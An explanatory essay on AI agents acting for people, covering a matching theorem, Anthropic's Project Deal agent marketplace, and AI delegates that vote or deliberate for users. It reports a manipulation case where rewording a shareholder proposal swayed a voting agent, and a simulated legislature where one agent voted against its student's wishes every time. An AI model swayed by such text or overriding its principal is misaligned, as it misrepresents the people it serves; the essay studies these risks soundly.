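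Adding attributes at first helps the platform a great deal. By Liang's formulas, with six attributes and the same error, an unlimited search finds someone about 0.17 away, while the closer of two people met in person is 0.79 away. Matching the platform's result would take roughly 30,000 meetings. But with very many attributes, nearly all the ball's volume is close to its surface, so almost everyone is nearly 1 away. Hardly any similar people exist to be found, so when two clones match, the most likely explanation is that errors made two dissimilar people look alike.

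Both kinds of search therefore become little better than picking one person at random, who is on average k/(k + 1) away. A second meeting reduces this distance by

k / ((2k + 1)(k + 1))

which is about 1/(2k) when k is large. The platform's advantage over a random pick shrinks faster than 1/k, so it eventually falls below the advantage of a second meeting. In Liang's numerical example, two meetings beat a platform with 10,000 candidates once there were 150 attributes.

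At that point, however, meeting two people is barely better than meeting one. With 150 attributes, one random person is 0.993 away on average and the better of two is 0.990 away. The theorem shows that a large pool can't make up for inaccurate clones, but meeting two people may still be a poor way to find a partner.

The result also depends on the assumption that the clone's error on each attribute stays the same as attributes are added. People's differences on each attribute shrink, typically from 0.58 with one attribute to 0.08 with 150, because everyone has to fit inside the same ball. If the errors shrank along with the differences, an unlimited search could keep its advantage. Liang also assumes that a meeting reveals compatibility perfectly, which is rarely true of a first date.

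The theorem and the marketplace simulation are compatible because the simulated customers cared about only six attributes. Dana's choice of employer probably depends on a manageable number of attributes too, whereas a choice of spouse may not. Liang finds that more accurate clones keep improving matches even where a larger pool doesn't. But the platform favors people whose clones are more accurate. If it has more data about one of two otherwise identical groups, it picks a match from that group more than half the time, and almost always when there are many attributes.

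### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how the agent should negotiate. The agents then traded without consulting anyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees later exchanged the goods.

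The researchers also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging goods. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price in the market was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

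People didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. This is a problem for Krier's expectation that competition will weed out bad agents, because people won't leave an agent they don't know is bad. Independent testers could help by giving the same brief to several agents and publishing the prices each one got.

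Other inequalities may be harder to remove. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power its user pays for. They also describe "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. These agents require little effort from customers but may steer them toward whatever benefits the platform.

Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference in Anthropic's market. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that was because they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and the results varied more than when people negotiated with each other. Everyone's agent used the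 same model, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), so the differences came from the people who wrote the prompts. Skill at instructing an agent could therefore become another advantage.

The trial shows that agents can complete ordinary sales between friendly colleagues at an AI company, who each had $100 from their employer to spend. It didn't test how agents would cope with fraud or manipulation by professional sellers. The short interviews also left gaps in what the agents knew. One agent judged its principal's taste very well but didn't know what he owned, and bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

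### Briefing an agent to vote

Agents can also represent people in group decisions. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which 30 undergraduates briefed agents to vote on their behalf. *Habermolt* reports on a public platform where agents deliberate for their users. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose agents that vote on behalf of people who invest through mutual funds.

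| | Stanford class | Habermolt | Shareholder proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it records views | A conversation, stored as structured answers that the agent reads before voting | An interview, from which the agent writes a free-text memory | Background, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, repeated over time |
| How it checks the agent | Against votes the students had already cast | Users review its actions, and a model flags likely misrepresentations | Against investors' real votes on existing proposals |
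| How people revise | More conversation before the test, but no changes during the simulated legislature | They can edit the memory, opinions and rankings at any time | They read the agent's reasons and correct it |

Before the class, the students voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that their votes would later test an agent. The agents matched those votes 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. Even that modest lead may overstate the agents' ability, because an agent that followed the class majority might have done as well if most students voted alike.

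Two agents got all ten votes right. One student had noticed that her agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, and asked it for ten questions it predicted she would find difficult. The other had told his agent to argue with his answers. Free Systems calculates that coin-flipping agents would produce two perfect scores about once in 4,600 tries. But if each of 30 agents had a 62 percent chance of getting each vote right, at least two would get perfect scores about 3 percent of the time. Two successes picked out after the results were known don't show that the students' methods work, but the methods are worth testing on a larger group.

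The following week, the agents voted on three divisive proposals in a simulated legislature. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy other agents' votes, and the students could only watch. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on votes for the other two, and the student was pleased. Another voted against its student's wishes every time. Many agents paid for votes that were already going their way. The briefings had mostly recorded what students thought about each issue, not what they would trade away or refuse to give up. The tokens were also worthless, so the exercise is weak evidence of how agents would bargain if their principals had something to lose.

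A voting agent also has to read text written by people who want its vote. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a personal agent backed a proposal at Microsoft after the author reworded the proposal to say that two advisory firms supported it and that its political framing was irrelevant. The agent misjudged the proposal, so knowing the principal's views better wouldn't have prevented this.

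### Deliberating without being there

On Habermolt, an agent can join a debate on its own if it judges that its memory of the user covers the topic. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements, and may add its own. The user can also ask to be interviewed on the topic first. The rankings determine which statement wins, and the platform recounts them whenever something changes.

Agents that joined a debate on their own and wrote from memory gave more similar opinions than agents that followed an interview with their user on the topic. Opinions in the same debate had an average similarity of 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, on a software measure that scores identical texts as 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. This suggests that the agents were partly giving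 the language model's usual view of a topic. But only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who ask for an interview may already have more unusual views. Nobody asked the users how well the opinions represented them.

Interviews can also shape the opinions they record. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent may lean toward a ban when asked about children's mental health, and against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

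The winning statements tended to be bland. On a five-point scale of how easily a policymaker could act on them, two AI judges gave them averages of 2.2 and 1.5. A model that simply read all the opinions and aimed for specific statements scored 3.9 and 2.9. *Habermolt* concludes that specific statements represent the agents less well, but its two judges disagreed about this, and the users themselves would be better judges. One judge rated the specific statements as more representative than ones from a plain prompt in 26 percent of cases, and the other did so in 87 percent.

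Only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion that their agent had submitted. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have checked. If users rarely check, being able to edit everything does little to ensure that an agent represents their views accurately.

### Voting for shareholders

Mutual funds usually vote on behalf of the people who invest through them. Some now let investors choose among preset voting policies, but only 2 percent of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot of such a program. Fulay and colleagues propose having a language model estimate the probability that each investor supports a proposal, then weighting these probabilities by how much each person has invested.

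Suppose three investors hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of a fund, and the model estimates their chances of supporting a climate proposal at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Weighted by their holdings, support is 61 percent. If the fund first rounds each probability to a yes or no, only the first investor counts as a yes, and support is 50 percent. Fulay and colleagues leave both options open, but if the fund then votes all its shares with the majority, the choice could determine how the fund votes.

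Fulay and colleagues also suggest that the agents could eventually predict how investors would vote if they had more time and knowledge. That would be much harder to check, because there is no real vote to compare the prediction with. A fund could give a sample of investors a day to study a proposal and see whether the agents had predicted their conclusions. So far the idea is only a proposal, and they call for pilots with asset managers.

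### Old instructions and absent principals

An agent's instructions can become outdated while it is still using them. Shahidi and colleagues note that agents can start negotiating much earlier than people would, for instance in January 2026 for a summer rental in 2027. By the time such a deal closed, the instructions could be more than a year old. In a job search that long, Dana's four o'clock limit could stop applying while her agent kept following it.

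When a user corrects their agent's memory on Habermolt, the change affects the agent's future opinions but not those it has already submitted. The user has to find and fix each of those separately, so a correction takes more work the more active the agent has been. The platform also can't distinguish between the agent making a mistake and the user changing their mind, though old opinions should be corrected by default only if the agent made a mistake. A simple improvement would be to ask the user which it was. Agents could also confirm old instructions with the user before making a binding agreement.

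*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests whether negotiating agents consult their principals and handle changes to their instructions. Its principals are simulated, and real ones may be harder to get a reply from. Habermolt emailed users about the action most likely to have misrepresented them, but Low and Duys found that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing their views. In a comment, the instructor of the Stanford class (Free Systems) compared the task of updating an agent to forced software updates.

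People may also stop forming views of their own. Low and Duys worry that people who send an agent to argue for them will lose the skills that arguing builds. They also accept that predicting someone's vote doesn't give an agent a mandate to cast it. Some Stanford participants felt at times that they were letting Claude do their thinking. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes an advisor that proposes actions for a person to decide on, a coach that criticizes the person's own proposals, and a delegate that decides while the person watches. An advisor or a coach would keep people more involved than a delegate, but save them less time.

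How much people lose by delegating depends on what they were doing before. Someone who used to attend town meetings and now sends an agent gives up something valuable, while a small investor who never voted loses little. Fulay and colleagues suggest that an agent that explains its votes might even get such investors interested. A pilot could test this by giving some investors an agent and others only a summary of each proposal, then comparing after a year how well each group understood the companies they owned shares in.
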